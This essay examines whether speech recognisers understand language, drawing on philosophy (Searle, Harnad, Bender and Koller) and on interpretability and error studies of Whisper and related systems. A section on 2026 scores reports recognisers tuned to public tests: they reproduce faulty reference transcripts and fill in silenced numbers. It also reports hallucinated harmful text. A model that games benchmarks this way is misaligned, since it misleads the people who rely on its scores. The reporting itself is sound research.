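Noam Chomsky is often quoted on this side of the dispute. Make's *IBM's Watson vs Humans, Noam Chomsky, Stephen Wolfram* (2011) excerpts an interview in which he said "Watson understands nothing" and called it a bigger steamroller. But Chomsky usually judged programs as he would any theory, by the insight they give. In an interview on Singularity Weblog's *Noam Chomsky*, he described a program as "a theory written in an arcane, complex notation". Whether a recogniser helps linguists understand language is a separate question from whether the recogniser understands anything. A machine could understand speech even if its builders had no idea how, and a program could be a good theory of language without understanding anything.

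People do not meet the strict standard either. They mishear, misinterpret questions, and often finish a conversation without settling exactly what "some" covered. Defenders of the standard can answer that these count as mistakes only because there was a definite meaning to get right. For example, a nurse who is 90% sure that the order was "do not give" is unsure which of two definite instructions she received.

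A harder problem is that an analysis only produces more symbols. A program could turn the sailor's remark into TAKE-DOWN(WE, SAIL), but SAIL is no more connected to a real sail than the word "sail" was. The defender can say that the symbols get their meaning from the rest of the program, which might use them to answer questions. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, directed his best-known argument at programs of that sort.

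### The Chinese Room takes dictation

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) targeted the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Anyone can tell that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could also infer such unstated facts, because they contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

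Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first, and then a third, with rules for which symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program also has no understanding, not even the partial kind he has of German.

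Searle thought the program in his Chinese room argument lacked intentionality, the feature by which a belief or desire is about something. Computers, he wrote, have "only a syntax but no semantics".

The Chinese room argument can be adapted to speech recognition. Suppose a person who knows no Chinese receives sheets of numbers instead of stories. Unknown to this person, each sheet describes a hundredth of a second of Mandarin speech by the 39 numbers that a classical recogniser computes, so a two-second remark arrives as 200 sheets and 7,800 numbers. One book gives formulas for scoring each sheet against the possible speech sounds. Another lists the sounds that make up each character, and a third gives the probability of each character after any two others. The person adds up the scores, drops low-scoring strings along the way, and copies out the characters with the best total. When the speaker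 mentions a white deer, the person writes "white deer" rather than "egret", which sounds the same in Mandarin, because the third book gives "white deer" a higher probability after the preceding characters.

The transcript is perfect, and the person who wrote it doesn't know that it concerns an animal, or that the numbers came from speech.

This version is easier to believe than Searle's original because we don't have to imagine rules that could answer any question. Engineers have built the tables it uses, and a trigram recogniser is little more than those tables plus arithmetic done faster than a person could do it. But this version proves less, since Bramwell's patient had already shown that someone can transcribe without understanding. Searle needed answers as good as a native speaker's because his conclusion was about every possible program.

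The best-known reply, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands, and the person is only one part of it. Turing seems to have held a similar view. *Kurt Kurzweil's Systemhood Argument vs. Searle's Chinese Room Argument* (2015), a blog essay, quotes Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who wrote that no cybernetician had said a computer's valves thought, any more than anyone would say that nerve cells do.

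Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese. In the dictation version, someone who had memorised the three books could write down Mandarin conversations without knowing what they were about.

Block objected that we cannot infer a system's ignorance from the ignorance of a person who is part of it. Memorising the rules doesn't obviously change this. Someone who had memorised a chess program as a set of operations on numbers might beat a grandmaster without knowing that the numbers were chess moves, yet it would be strange to deny that something in that person's head was playing chess. So Searle's example does not prove that no program can understand. But the blog essay is right that putting a person and a rulebook together doesn't explain how understanding arises. Supporters of the systems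 reply can at least point to the original room's good answers. The dictation room produces only correctly chosen characters, so they have much less reason to say that it understands.

Others reply that the computer needs a body. If it controlled a robot with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, its symbols would connect with the world. Searle noted that this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this, and he still has nothing except symbols.

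A dictation machine already partly meets the robot reply's condition, because its numbers come from a microphone and change with the sounds around it. Searle's answer still applies, since the person with the sheets doesn't know about the microphone. If he is right, a better microphone or an added camera would only give the person more sheets. People who find the robot reply convincing think the connection itself matters, whether or not the person knows about it, so for them the important question is what a microphone connects a machine to.

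Searle also warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a program that simulates a typist produces a real transcript, and one that simulates an accountant produces correct accounts. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like accounts, so the comparison can't settle the question.

### Connecting words to things

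The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave the problem its usual name, symbol grounding. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone would only move from one set of meaningless symbols to another. Harnad thought a system could avoid this if it learned to recognise some kinds of thing through its senses and attached its basic words to them. It could then use those words to define others. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a description.

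Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied a similar idea to language models. They distinguish form, the observable side of language, from meaning, which links form to what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest, because it has never connected any word with a stick or a bear.

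Unlike the octopus, a recogniser receives real sound from the world, so it can link words to things, but only when those things are sounds. If the islanders had a telephone, the octopus would hear their voices and might learn to tell the speakers apart or to detect fear. If a dog barked whenever someone said "the dog is barking", the octopus could connect "barking" with the noise. Similarly, a recogniser trained on captions that mark applause can connect "applause" with clapping.

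For most words, a recogniser learns a link between the word's sound and its spelling. Bender and Koller count both mouth movements and marks on a page as form, so this link joins one form to another. The sound of "jib" carries no information about triangular sails, and a recogniser cannot learn from pronunciation how a sail differs from a sale. Access to speech therefore seems to ground very little beyond sound.

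One objection is that people talk successfully about things they have never met. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that words refer partly because of their history in a community. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. A language model learns from words with such a history, so its words may refer as well. If so, "sail" in the sailor's transcript refers to a sail. But "sail" in a photocopied letter also refers to a sail, and the photocopier does not understand the word. So even if a machine's words have meanings, the machine may not grasp them.

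Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) object that reference is the wrong place to look for meaning. Many words have meaning without referring to any object, and much of what people know about a word is how it relates to other words and ideas. On this view, a system that learned enough of these relations would learn much of the meaning. A trigram table holds too few of them, since nothing in it links "jib" to "mast" or "wind".

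Defenders of grounding can answer that relations among symbols don't connect any of them to the world, as in Harnad's dictionary. But they have lost some of their evidence. Bender and Koller expected a system trained on form to fail on new practical problems, yet current language models give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. Defenders can still reply that these models have learned from more than form, since developers also train many of them on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers, or that giving useful advice is not the same as grasping meaning. If they rely only on the second reply, success at any task will no longer count as evidence against them.

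### Inferring what the speaker probably meant

At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky criticised the idea that a statistical model succeeds if it approximates "unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who had switched from logical rules to statistics after about 14 years, replied at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He takes Chomsky to be arguing that engineering success is irrelevant to science, that describing facts accurately is no substitute for finding principles, and that statistical models give no insight. On Norvig's reading, Chomsky also objects that these models simulate language in the wrong way, since people don't choose the third word of a sentence by consulting a table of probabilities.

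Norvig agrees that no model that predicts each word from a fixed number of earlier words can cover all of English. Chomsky's own example can be shortened to "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment." A trigram model predicts the verb from only the two words before it, "ever, ever", so it gives "fiddles" the same probability after "she" as after "I", where the right word is "fiddle". A longer context doesn't solve the problem, because a speaker can always add another "ever". (A recogniser can usually still choose the right word, since "fiddle" and "fiddles" sound different.) But this limitation comes from the fixed context. Norvig points out that other probabilistic models use sentence structure, and that every model without probabilities is a special case of a probabilistic model, in which every probability is 0 or 1.

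Norvig's more important argument is that Chomsky began with the speaker's side of a conversation. A speaker already knows what to say and might choose the words without using probability, but a listener gets a noisy, ambiguous signal and has to decide "what did the speaker most likely mean?" Norvig therefore calls interpretation "an inherently probabilistic problem" and gives speech recognition as the standard example.

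This is a good reason to think that understanding involves statistical inference, but not that every statistical inference is understanding, and Norvig does not claim that it is. A spam filter also infers something from noisy evidence. Even his own example falls short, because a speech recogniser estimates which words the speaker most likely said, not what the speaker most likely meant. The dictation machine compares "sail" with "sale" but never compares possible meanings of the whole remark. Norvig's remedy is a probabilistic model that also covers grammar, meaning and context. A machine that inferred meanings in that way would have a much stronger claim to understanding than a trigram recogniser.

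Norvig also gives an example that bears on understanding, although he uses it to discuss insight. If every US Supreme Court justice shakes hands with every other, the number of handshakes among *n* justices is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A table of the answers for zero to nine justices describes the same facts. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would still give the answer, 45, while the table would have no entry for it.

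In an interview with himself on the website for his book *How to Create a Mind*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil responds to the criticism that Watson works by statistical probabilities and not by "true understanding". He argues that if using probabilities rules out true understanding, then "the human brain has no true understanding either", because people also resolve ambiguities by considering how likely each interpretation is. He was writing about Watson, not dictation software, but he developed speech recognisers in the 1980s and 1990s and believes that the mathematics of the neocortex is very similar to that of hierarchical hidden Markov models.

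If the brain does work in this way, Kurzweil has refuted the argument that a machine can't understand because it uses statistics, but he has not shown that using statistics makes a machine understand. Brains and adding machines both use electricity, and only brains understand. Kurzweil himself insists that Watson's method was far richer than counting word sequences. But then the richer structure, not the statistics, counts in Watson's favour, and a trigram recogniser has very little of that structure.

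### Looking for the right mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects connect. They apply this idea to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, and distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, a network has a single internal representation that unites many appearances of the same thing. At the next, state-of-the-world understanding, it links such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. At the highest, principled understanding, it has learned a compact rule that connects many facts, as the handshake formula replaces the table.

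They see signs of the last step in "grokking", which a researcher discovered after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, then abruptly began to handle new ones well. Networks that make this change usually also become simpler inside, as if they had replaced a long list of examples with a rule.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding is a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that researchers found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and reached its strongest activity only for that bridge. Because this correlation alone might be a coincidence of training, the researchers also forced the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form,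 the model then answered that it was the bridge. Following Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026), Beckmann and Queloz hold that a real representation must play such a causal role and help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

The dictation machine's equivalent would be a "sail" pattern that becomes active when people talk about jibs, yachts or masts, and stays inactive when they talk about discounts. If researchers strengthened it during an ambiguous recording, the transcript should change from "sale" to "sail". The trigram recogniser can't contain such a pattern.

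These conditions may be too easy to satisfy. A classical recogniser has a set of states for the "b" in "table". They respond to that sound in many different voices, they help determine the transcript, and training has adjusted them to do so. If meeting these conditions is enough for Claude to have a concept of the bridge, then IBM's recogniser had a concept of "b".

Someone who thinks understanding comes in degrees can accept this and say that the recogniser had a modest grasp of English speech sounds but none of sails. Beckmann and Queloz also expect a single network to mix sophisticated mechanisms with crude ones, so they ask which mechanism did a particular job. A neural recogniser might type "sail" in one sentence because of what the sentence is about, and in another only because "set sail" is a common phrase. Searle would say that all these mechanisms are more symbols. Beckmann and Queloz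 answer part of this objection by drawing on Mollo and Millière (2025), who argue that training selects internal states for what they do. That gives a state a function, so it can be active by mistake, much as a person can apply a concept wrongly. This makes the states less like arbitrary squiggles, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that only a brain, or something with the same causal powers, can have thoughts about anything.

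### Whether understanding needs experience

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought nobody had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

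Searle's 1980 argument depends on intentionality, the property of being about something, and his definition of it doesn't mention experience. In the 1990s he connected intentionality to consciousness, arguing that a mental state can be about something only if it is at least the kind of state that could become conscious. Harnad has also come to think that grounding is not enough for meaning, because understanding a sentence feels like something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats consciousness and understanding as separable, since a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any natural language.

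Kurzweil considers the Turing test a valid test of consciousness, and at the time of the interview he believed no computer had passed it. Yet he credited Watson with some understanding, so he evidently didn't think understanding required consciousness. Beckmann and Queloz define understanding by the connections a system grasps, and none of their three levels involves experience.

If Jefferson or the later Searle is right, we can't tell from a recogniser's errors whether it understands, because a machine without experience could make the same errors. Evidence from errors and internal workings is relevant on the other views.

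| Account | Verdict on a trigram recogniser | What would change the verdict for a neural recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting response | No: it types whatever it hears | Sensible answers to unfamiliar questions, which a machine that only transcribes can't give |
| Explicit analysis | No: it represents neither sentence structure nor literal meaning | Internal states that record who did what to whom, and that alter the transcript when researchers change them |
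| Intentionality (Searle) | No, none at all | Nothing in its program or output; only hardware with the causal powers of a brain |
| Grounding | No, except perhaps for words about sounds | Training that connects words with things other than speech, such as pictures or actions; for Piantadosi and Hill, a rich enough web of relations between concepts |
| Statistical inference | Only in part: it infers words, not meanings | Signs that it weighs what the speaker might mean, such as a correct choice that depends on the sense of earlier sentences |
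| Graded mechanisms | A little, of speech sounds only | A "sail" pattern that responds to many ways of talking about sails and changes the transcript when researchers strengthen it |

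## Do modern recognisers make any use of meaning?

In 2016, Microsoft's researchers said that their recogniser transcribed telephone calls as well as people do. They had first needed to measure how well people do it, because the human word error rate most researchers quoted, 4%, came from a "personal communication" with no published data behind it. *Achieving human parity in conversational speech recognition* describes how they made the measurement. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription firm every week, where one person typed out each recording and another listened again and corrected the transcript. One week the researchers added the test calls to the batch without telling the transcribers.

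The calls came from the Switchboard collection, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and the CallHome collection, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. IBM researchers suspected that people could do better than Microsoft's figures suggested, and ran a more thorough test, which Saon, Kurata and colleagues describe in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three experienced transcribers each typed out all the calls, and a fourth checked their work.

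| Word error rate | Switchboard (strangers) | CallHome (friends and family) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's recogniser, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On IBM's figures, the machine was close to a careful person on calls between strangers but well behind on calls between friends.

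The difference between the two human scores on CallHome may have something to do with meaning. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports that IBM's transcribers could listen to the entire conversation, while Microsoft's heard only short stretches of one speaker at a time, as the machine did. Someone who has followed a whole family call has a better chance of making out a mumbled name or a private expression. If that explains the difference, context improved people's scores by several percentage points, much as Pierce would have predicted. But IBM's transcribers also made about 12 to 18 passes through the recordings between them, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from context and how much from repeated listening.

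There is no single human error rate for a machine to match. Very careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1–4.5% of words in similar calls, and quick ones on 9.6%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a finding that 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcribers are "judgment calls" about contractions, hesitations and fast or difficult speech. An error rate below about 4% on such calls therefore mostly measures whether the recogniser made the same choices as the person who wrote the reference transcript. The best published result on Switchboard was 4.3% by 2022, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022).

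Recognisers may also have had an unfair advantage, because 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four. The machine made more errors on them (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who had not trained on anybody's voice. These four people were probably harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to be sure.

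### Mistakes that people avoid and mistakes they share

Microsoft's recogniser and its human transcribers mostly made the same kinds of mistake, such as dropping or confusing short words like "and", "it" and "a". Speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe also tended to be hard for people, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome.

Stolcke and Droppo found one clear exception. A speaker who says "uh" usually wants to keep talking, while one who says "uh-huh" is inviting the other person to continue. The machine wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, while the transcribers did so 5 times and 4 times. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people notice the difference because the two sounds have opposite functions in a conversation, and that a recogniser would do better if it modelled the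 dialogue.

This is the best example in their comparison of a mistake that a listener who understood the conversation would avoid, but it added only about 0.2 percentage points to the machine's error rate on CallHome. It also doesn't show that the transcribers were following the conversation, because they heard one side of it in short pieces. They were probably relying on tone, timing and their knowledge of what people use these sounds for.

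The IBM recogniser's most common errors include others that an attentive listener would seldom make. On CallHome it wrote "them" for "him" 16 times, "to" for "two" 8 times and "to" for "too" 7 times. In quick speech, "him" and "them" can both sound something like "'em", but a listener usually knows whether the speaker means one person or several. "Two" and "to" sound the same, but the grammar of the sentence normally shows which is meant. None of these mistakes is among the ten that IBM's best transcriber made most often.

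Other human errors came from a lack of knowledge. For the name "Bentsy" in the CallHome recordings, Microsoft's transcribers wrote "Bensi" and IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji". Understanding a conversation doesn't help much with spelling an unfamiliar name. More surprisingly, the same IBM transcriber left out "not" 13 times on CallHome and inserted it 10 times. The lists don't show how many of these errors reversed the meaning of a sentence, and some may come from how contractions were scored. Still, a person who understands English can drop or add a "not", the kind of error that would matter most on a hospital ward.

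At a speech technology conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo informally tested whether people could tell a machine's transcription errors from a human's, as they might if the machine's errors made less sense. They showed visitors the correct transcript of an utterance beside the human and machine versions, with the errors highlighted, and asked which version was the human one. Visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), not significantly better than guessing. They read single utterances without audio, so they could not have noticed an error that made sense in itself but was wrong for the conversation. The language models in Microsoft's recogniser also worked on one utterance at a time, so they were least equipped to prevent errors of this kind.

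### What the scores of 2026 measure

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers, with figures updated to March 2026. The best had an average error rate of 5.42% over eight English test sets of short clips, which include audiobooks, meetings, financial calls and speeches in the European Parliament. On long recordings, the best system averaged 7.32%. The largest version of Whisper had error rates of 7.44% on the short clips and 11.2% on the long recordings.

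Tests on clearly read speech no longer separate the leading recognisers, some of which get little more than 1% of the words in clear audiobooks wrong. Hugging Face, which hosts the Open ASR Leaderboard, calls scripted speech in American accents "often saturated" in its announcement *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), and contrasts it with conversation and other accents. The leaderboard also can't reliably show whether recognisers still confuse "uh" with "uh-huh", because its scoring deletes filler words before counting errors.

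The company had added private test recordings because developers can tune a recogniser to a public test. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report odd results of such tuning in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a study of 11 open recognisers. In one clip from the European Parliament, a speaker audibly says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you", as did six of the 11 recognisers. When the researchers had a generic synthetic voice speak the same sentence, all 11 included the words. Something in the sound of the original recording had evidently triggered a tendency to match the faulty reference. The recognisers that showed this tendency reproduced errors in the reference transcripts 18–30% of the time.

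The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. On a standard audiobook test, some of the highest-scoring recognisers filled in the exact missing number roughly 30–40% of the time. A person could guess some of those numbers from the rest of the sentence, but several recognisers did worse on newly recorded audiobooks, so they seem to have relied partly on having learned the test. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that this behaviour is common among the highest scorers on two public tests.

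These results make a low error rate weaker evidence that a recogniser follows what people say, because part of the score may come from recognising the sound of a particular collection of recordings. That is a cruder kind of pattern matching than any Pullum described. However, the same recognisers also transcribe words correctly in other recordings, so the results lower the estimate of their ability only a little.

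### Sentences that nobody said

Neural recognisers can also write fluent sentences that nobody spoke, a mistake transcribers rarely make. Engineers call these sentences hallucinations. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in 2023. The speakers were 437 people in the United States, some with aphasia, answering interview questions.

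Koenecke and colleagues found the invented text by comparing two Whisper transcripts of the same recording, made on different dates. Whisper usually transcribed the spoken words the same way both times, but the invented words changed. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second added a step about dipping sticks in egg wash. When another speaker described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added that someone had killed a number of people.

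A manual check found invented text in 1.4% of transcripts, and 38% of those cases were judged harmful because they included violence, false associations or false claims of authority. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invention that was identical both times a recording was transcribed. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, 12 of the 187 recordings that had produced invented text still did.

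Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%). Speakers with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their recording time contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. Across all speakers, recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise were more likely to produce inventions. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable inventions. This is weak evidence that the other services don't have the problem, because they had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

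Later researchers have tested recognisers on sound with no speech in it. The correct transcript is empty, so any text counts as invented, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that Whisper wrote something in 40.3% of 301,317 such runs, and that a few stock phrases made up most of the output. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports 99.97% for Whisper and 13.52% for a CTC recogniser, which has no decoder. The gap between the two Whisper figures shows how much the result depends on the sounds and settings researchers choose.

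Newer recognisers do this too. On a set of noise recordings, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) gives rates of 25.2% for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, and 29.3% for FunASR. Whisper is still widely used, although it is no longer the most accurate recogniser. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that its faults can spread because developers have trained other recognisers on its transcripts.

These mistakes can support either side of the dispute. The recipe was about food, like the speaker's words, so the decoder had picked up the subject from a few words and continued it for longer than a trigram model plausibly could. But a person who understood the speaker would also have known that she had stopped talking. Warren's listeners heard an "s" that was not there, but the rest of the word left almost no other possibility, whereas nothing in the peanut-butter recording suggested a mixing bowl.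 Whisper's decoder seems to keep predicting what comes next even when the sound gives it no information.

The stock phrases also suggest habit more than comprehension. Several of the invented phrases that Koenecke and colleagues collected thank the audience for watching, as many online videos do at the end. Whisper was trained on transcripts from the internet and could well have learned to associate silence or noise with these sign-offs.

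### Looking inside with probes

Errors are indirect evidence about what a network computes. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, most commonly with a probe. They play many recordings to a trained recogniser and save the activity of one layer, a long list of numbers for each recording. They label each recording with a property, such as whether the word names a fruit or a piece of clothing, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, which is too simple a calculation to work out much itself. If it correctly labels recordings it was not trained on, the information must have been present in the network in a fairly accessible form.

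In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied probes to Whisper's largest version. A probe on its encoder could tell four English accents apart with 97% accuracy, and men's voices from women's with 94.6%, although Whisper was not trained to output either. To test for meaning, they made synthetic recordings of words from categories such as fruits, clothing, countries and weather, and trained probes to tell 66 pairs of categories apart. Average accuracy rose through the encoder's layers to 85.6% at the last one, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairs reached 96.7%.

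So information related to the meaning of words is present even in the part of the network that processes sound. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder "understands semantics", but a probe can't establish that much. If a probe is trained and tested on the same words, it may simply memorise which ones are fruits, in which case the network need only distinguish the words. Even a probe that succeeds with new words shows only that the network's activity differs between fruits and clothing, not that this difference affects the transcript.

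Glazer and colleagues also found that Whisper can contain information without using it. They collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper turns into coherent words. A probe on the decoder separated the two groups perfectly at layers 10 to 28 of 32, so Whisper contained the information that there was no speech but still wrote sentences. The probe measured the decoder's state at the end of the transcript, so the information might have appeared only after the words were written. But Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found similar information in the encoder, which finishes before the decoder writes anything.

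### Closer in sound than in sense

A probe can find information that accounts for very little of a network's activity. Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations Are More Phonetic than Semantic*, instead examined which words a network represents as similar. They studied wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and related networks, which engineers train on recordings without transcripts and then adapt for recognition and other tasks.

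"Dog" sounds like "dig" but means nearly the same as "puppy". Choi and colleagues collected many pairs of both kinds from recorded audiobooks. They took synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and counted two words as near-homophones if turning one into the other required changing no more than 40% of the sounds in the longer word. Then they measured how similar the network's activity was for the two words in each pair. They cut each word out of its recording and fed it in alone, so that the surrounding speech could not influence the result.

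In every layer of every network, near-homophones were more alike than synonyms. Synonyms were still more alike than random pairs, even when one word was English and the other was not, so the networks had learned something related to meaning without any text. Part of the gap between near-homophones and synonyms may come from the word lists, since WordNet groups "study" with "take", and few people would call those synonyms. Choi and colleagues also stress that the distance between two representations is different from the information they contain, so their result is compatible with the success of Glazer's probes. They did not test Whisper, which learned from transcripts.

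Their other experiment shows that a test of meaning can, like the bank's phone menu, require less understanding than it seems to. In one standard test, a network must identify what a speaker wants, such as turning on the bathroom lights. Speech networks get over 99% right, but Choi and colleagues got 100% with a simple program that received only a count of each word in the request, with no information about word order or meaning. Across the tests they tried, programs using word counts nearly always did as well as the networks or better.

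### Comparison with the brain

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, compared neural networks with human brains. Six volunteers listened to stories from a radio programme, and read the same stories, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers ran the stories through three networks trained on text and two trained on speech, wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of Whisper. For each network, they trained a regression to predict the activity at each point of the brain from the network's internal activity. They scored the predictions against how well one volunteer's brain activity predicted another's.

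Both kinds of network could predict activity in the brain regions that process language, whether it is heard or read. But a network might do this by tracking simple features such as word length, since passages with many long words differ from those with few in both sound and meaning. Oota and colleagues therefore used regression to remove from each network's activity whatever could be predicted from simple features, such as the number of letters, the speech sounds present and the energy at each frequency. The networks trained on text kept most of their ability to predict activity in the language regions, while the speech networks did no better than chance. The result was the same when the speech networks could use up to 64 seconds of sound at a time instead of the 2 seconds in the main test.

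The text networks still matched the brain's language regions after the same procedure, so the method was not simply too harsh. But the speech and text networks also differed in how much data they had learned from and what their training rewarded, as Oota and colleagues acknowledge. The main figures average over layers, which could hide a contribution from the few layers where Glazer's probes were most successful. A recogniser could also represent meaning in a form that this comparison with the brain does not detect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that whatever these speech networks shared with the brain's language regions was mostly about sound, but weaker evidence that they contained nothing about meaning.

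Speech networks may represent little meaning because of how they were trained, rather than because they can't learn more. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) reports that further training on the brain recordings of people listening to stories improved three speech networks' performance on tasks that depend on meaning. Ordinary recognisers don't receive this training, so the result doesn't show that they use meaning.

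### Changing the network and watching the transcript

To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to interfere with it. Glazer and colleagues used a method called patching. They ran Whisper on a recording and saved its internal activity, ran it again on white noise, and then repeated the first run with the activity of one component wholly or partly replaced:

patched activity = (1 − α) × activity from the recording + α × activity from the noise

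If the transcript changes, that component helped to produce it.

One study used 700 synthetic sentences in which the speaker says an unexpected phrase that sounds like a common one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the common phrase in 153 cases, or 22%. Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder but passes its output to a large language model, did so in 251, or 36%. This suggests that the language model biased the output more strongly towards common phrases. Sound still decided most cases, since Whisper avoided this mistake in the other 547 sentences.

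Glazer and colleagues then patched the sentences that had gone wrong by adding noise to the network's activity. Patching parts of Whisper's encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and patching parts of the decoder restored it in 126. These results indicate that expectations about words already influence the encoder, although engineers usually assume that the encoder handles sound and the decoder handles those expectations.

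The totals probably overstate how well the method works. They seem to count a sentence as restored if any one of many patches worked, and with so many attempts a few will succeed by luck. More importantly, the experiment can't show whether a network uses meaning or only favours familiar phrases. "White rice" is a very common phrase and "white lice" is a rare one, so a network could favour the first because those words often appeared together in its training data. Listeners would probably make some of the same mistakes, and with them too it would be hard to tell whether they were using meaning or just expecting a familiar phrase.

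Other interventions have revealed quite simple mechanisms behind some failures. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. Glazer and colleagues traced many of these loops to the parts of the decoder that draw on the encoder's output. Switching off one of its 640 attention heads, small components that determine what the network draws on at each step, suppressed 78.1% of the repetitions. *Calm-Whisper* reports that damping certain decoder heads cut the text invented during non-speech sound by more than 80%.

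Aparin and colleagues analysed the activity of Whisper's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. By adjusting the features related to invented text while Whisper was running, they reduced the rate at which it invented text for non-speech sound from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. For a smaller version, the rate fell from 72.63% to 14.11%. So the encoder's activity affects whether Whisper invents text, but without these adjustments that activity often fails to prevent the invention.

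Glazer and colleagues also skipped the last layers of the encoder and sent the partly processed sound to the decoder. One recording began, "Yes, I need repose." When the decoder received the output of the 26th of the 32 layers, Whisper produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." The sentence is good English and starts like the recording, but the rest has nothing to do with what the speaker said. With Qwen2-Audio, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the output for 390 of 400 recordings, in three languages. Glazer and colleagues suspect that it came from a set of recordings in the training data.

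### What neural recognisers can be said to use

Whisper's errors and its internal activity both count against the idea that a neural recogniser only matches sounds. Whisper could continue a recipe, and its predictions about words were strong enough to override what a speaker had said. Its internal activity also differed between words for fruits and words for clothing. It is therefore doubtful that a neural recogniser represents nothing about what words refer to, at least if "represent" only means containing usable information about a word's category.

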